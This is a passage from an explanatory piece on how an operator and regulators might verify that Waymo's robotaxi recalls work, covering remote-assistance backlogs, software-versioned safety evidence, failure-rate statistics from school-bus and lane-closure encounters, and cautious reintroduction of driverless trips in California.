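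A fix can also have side effects outside the car. Asking two remote workers about every school bus, in response to the Austin incident, would double the work these questions create, and a backlog like the one during the San Francisco power cut could build up just as children are travelling to school. Asking a second worker only when the first answer contradicts the car's cameras would add much less work, but it would not help when the cameras and the first worker make the same mistake.

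The safety case needs updating too. Engineers should label each piece of evidence with the software version it came from and the parts of the software it depends on. When the prediction software changes, they can find all the claims that relied on the old version, including claims about school buses that seem unrelated to prediction. Without these labels, they must either repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat.

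After release, the operator measures whether the remedy works, and miles are a poor unit for this. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, because that number is needed to calculate a failure rate. If cars had been passing one stopped bus in 1,000, for example, 3,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and 30,000 would show that it had fallen by at least nine-tenths.

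When nobody has counted the encounters, time is a rough substitute. The November recall lists 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days. If the incidents were independent, 11 days of similar driving without one would show that the rate had fallen, and about 110 days would show that it had fallen by 90%. But they were probably not independent, because five cars failed on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November, presumably because several met the same closure. Seven cars entering the same closure should count as closer to one incident than seven, so the operator should count closures and wait longer.

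Even a long period without incursions can mislead. If there were none between 25 June and the end of September (the reported count starts only in October), the June remedy would have appeared to work for 98 days before it failed eleven times. Something might have changed in October, such as the software, the amount of driving or the way crews laid out their cones. An operator therefore has to record the type of closure, the lighting and the software version as well as the number of passes, and treat a new type of closure as unverified.

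California will keep its restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, which is difficult while its cars cannot drive themselves on the state's freeways. Waymo can run simulations and build closures on a test track. If regulators allow it, people can also drive the cars past real closures while the software only records what it would have done. Correct choices at thousands of varied closures would be good evidence, but they wouldn't show what happens after a wrong choice, because the human driver never enters the closed lane. The first driverless trips should therefore be few and take place when little construction is planned, and they should stop again after an agreed number of incursions into closed lanes, perhaps just one.
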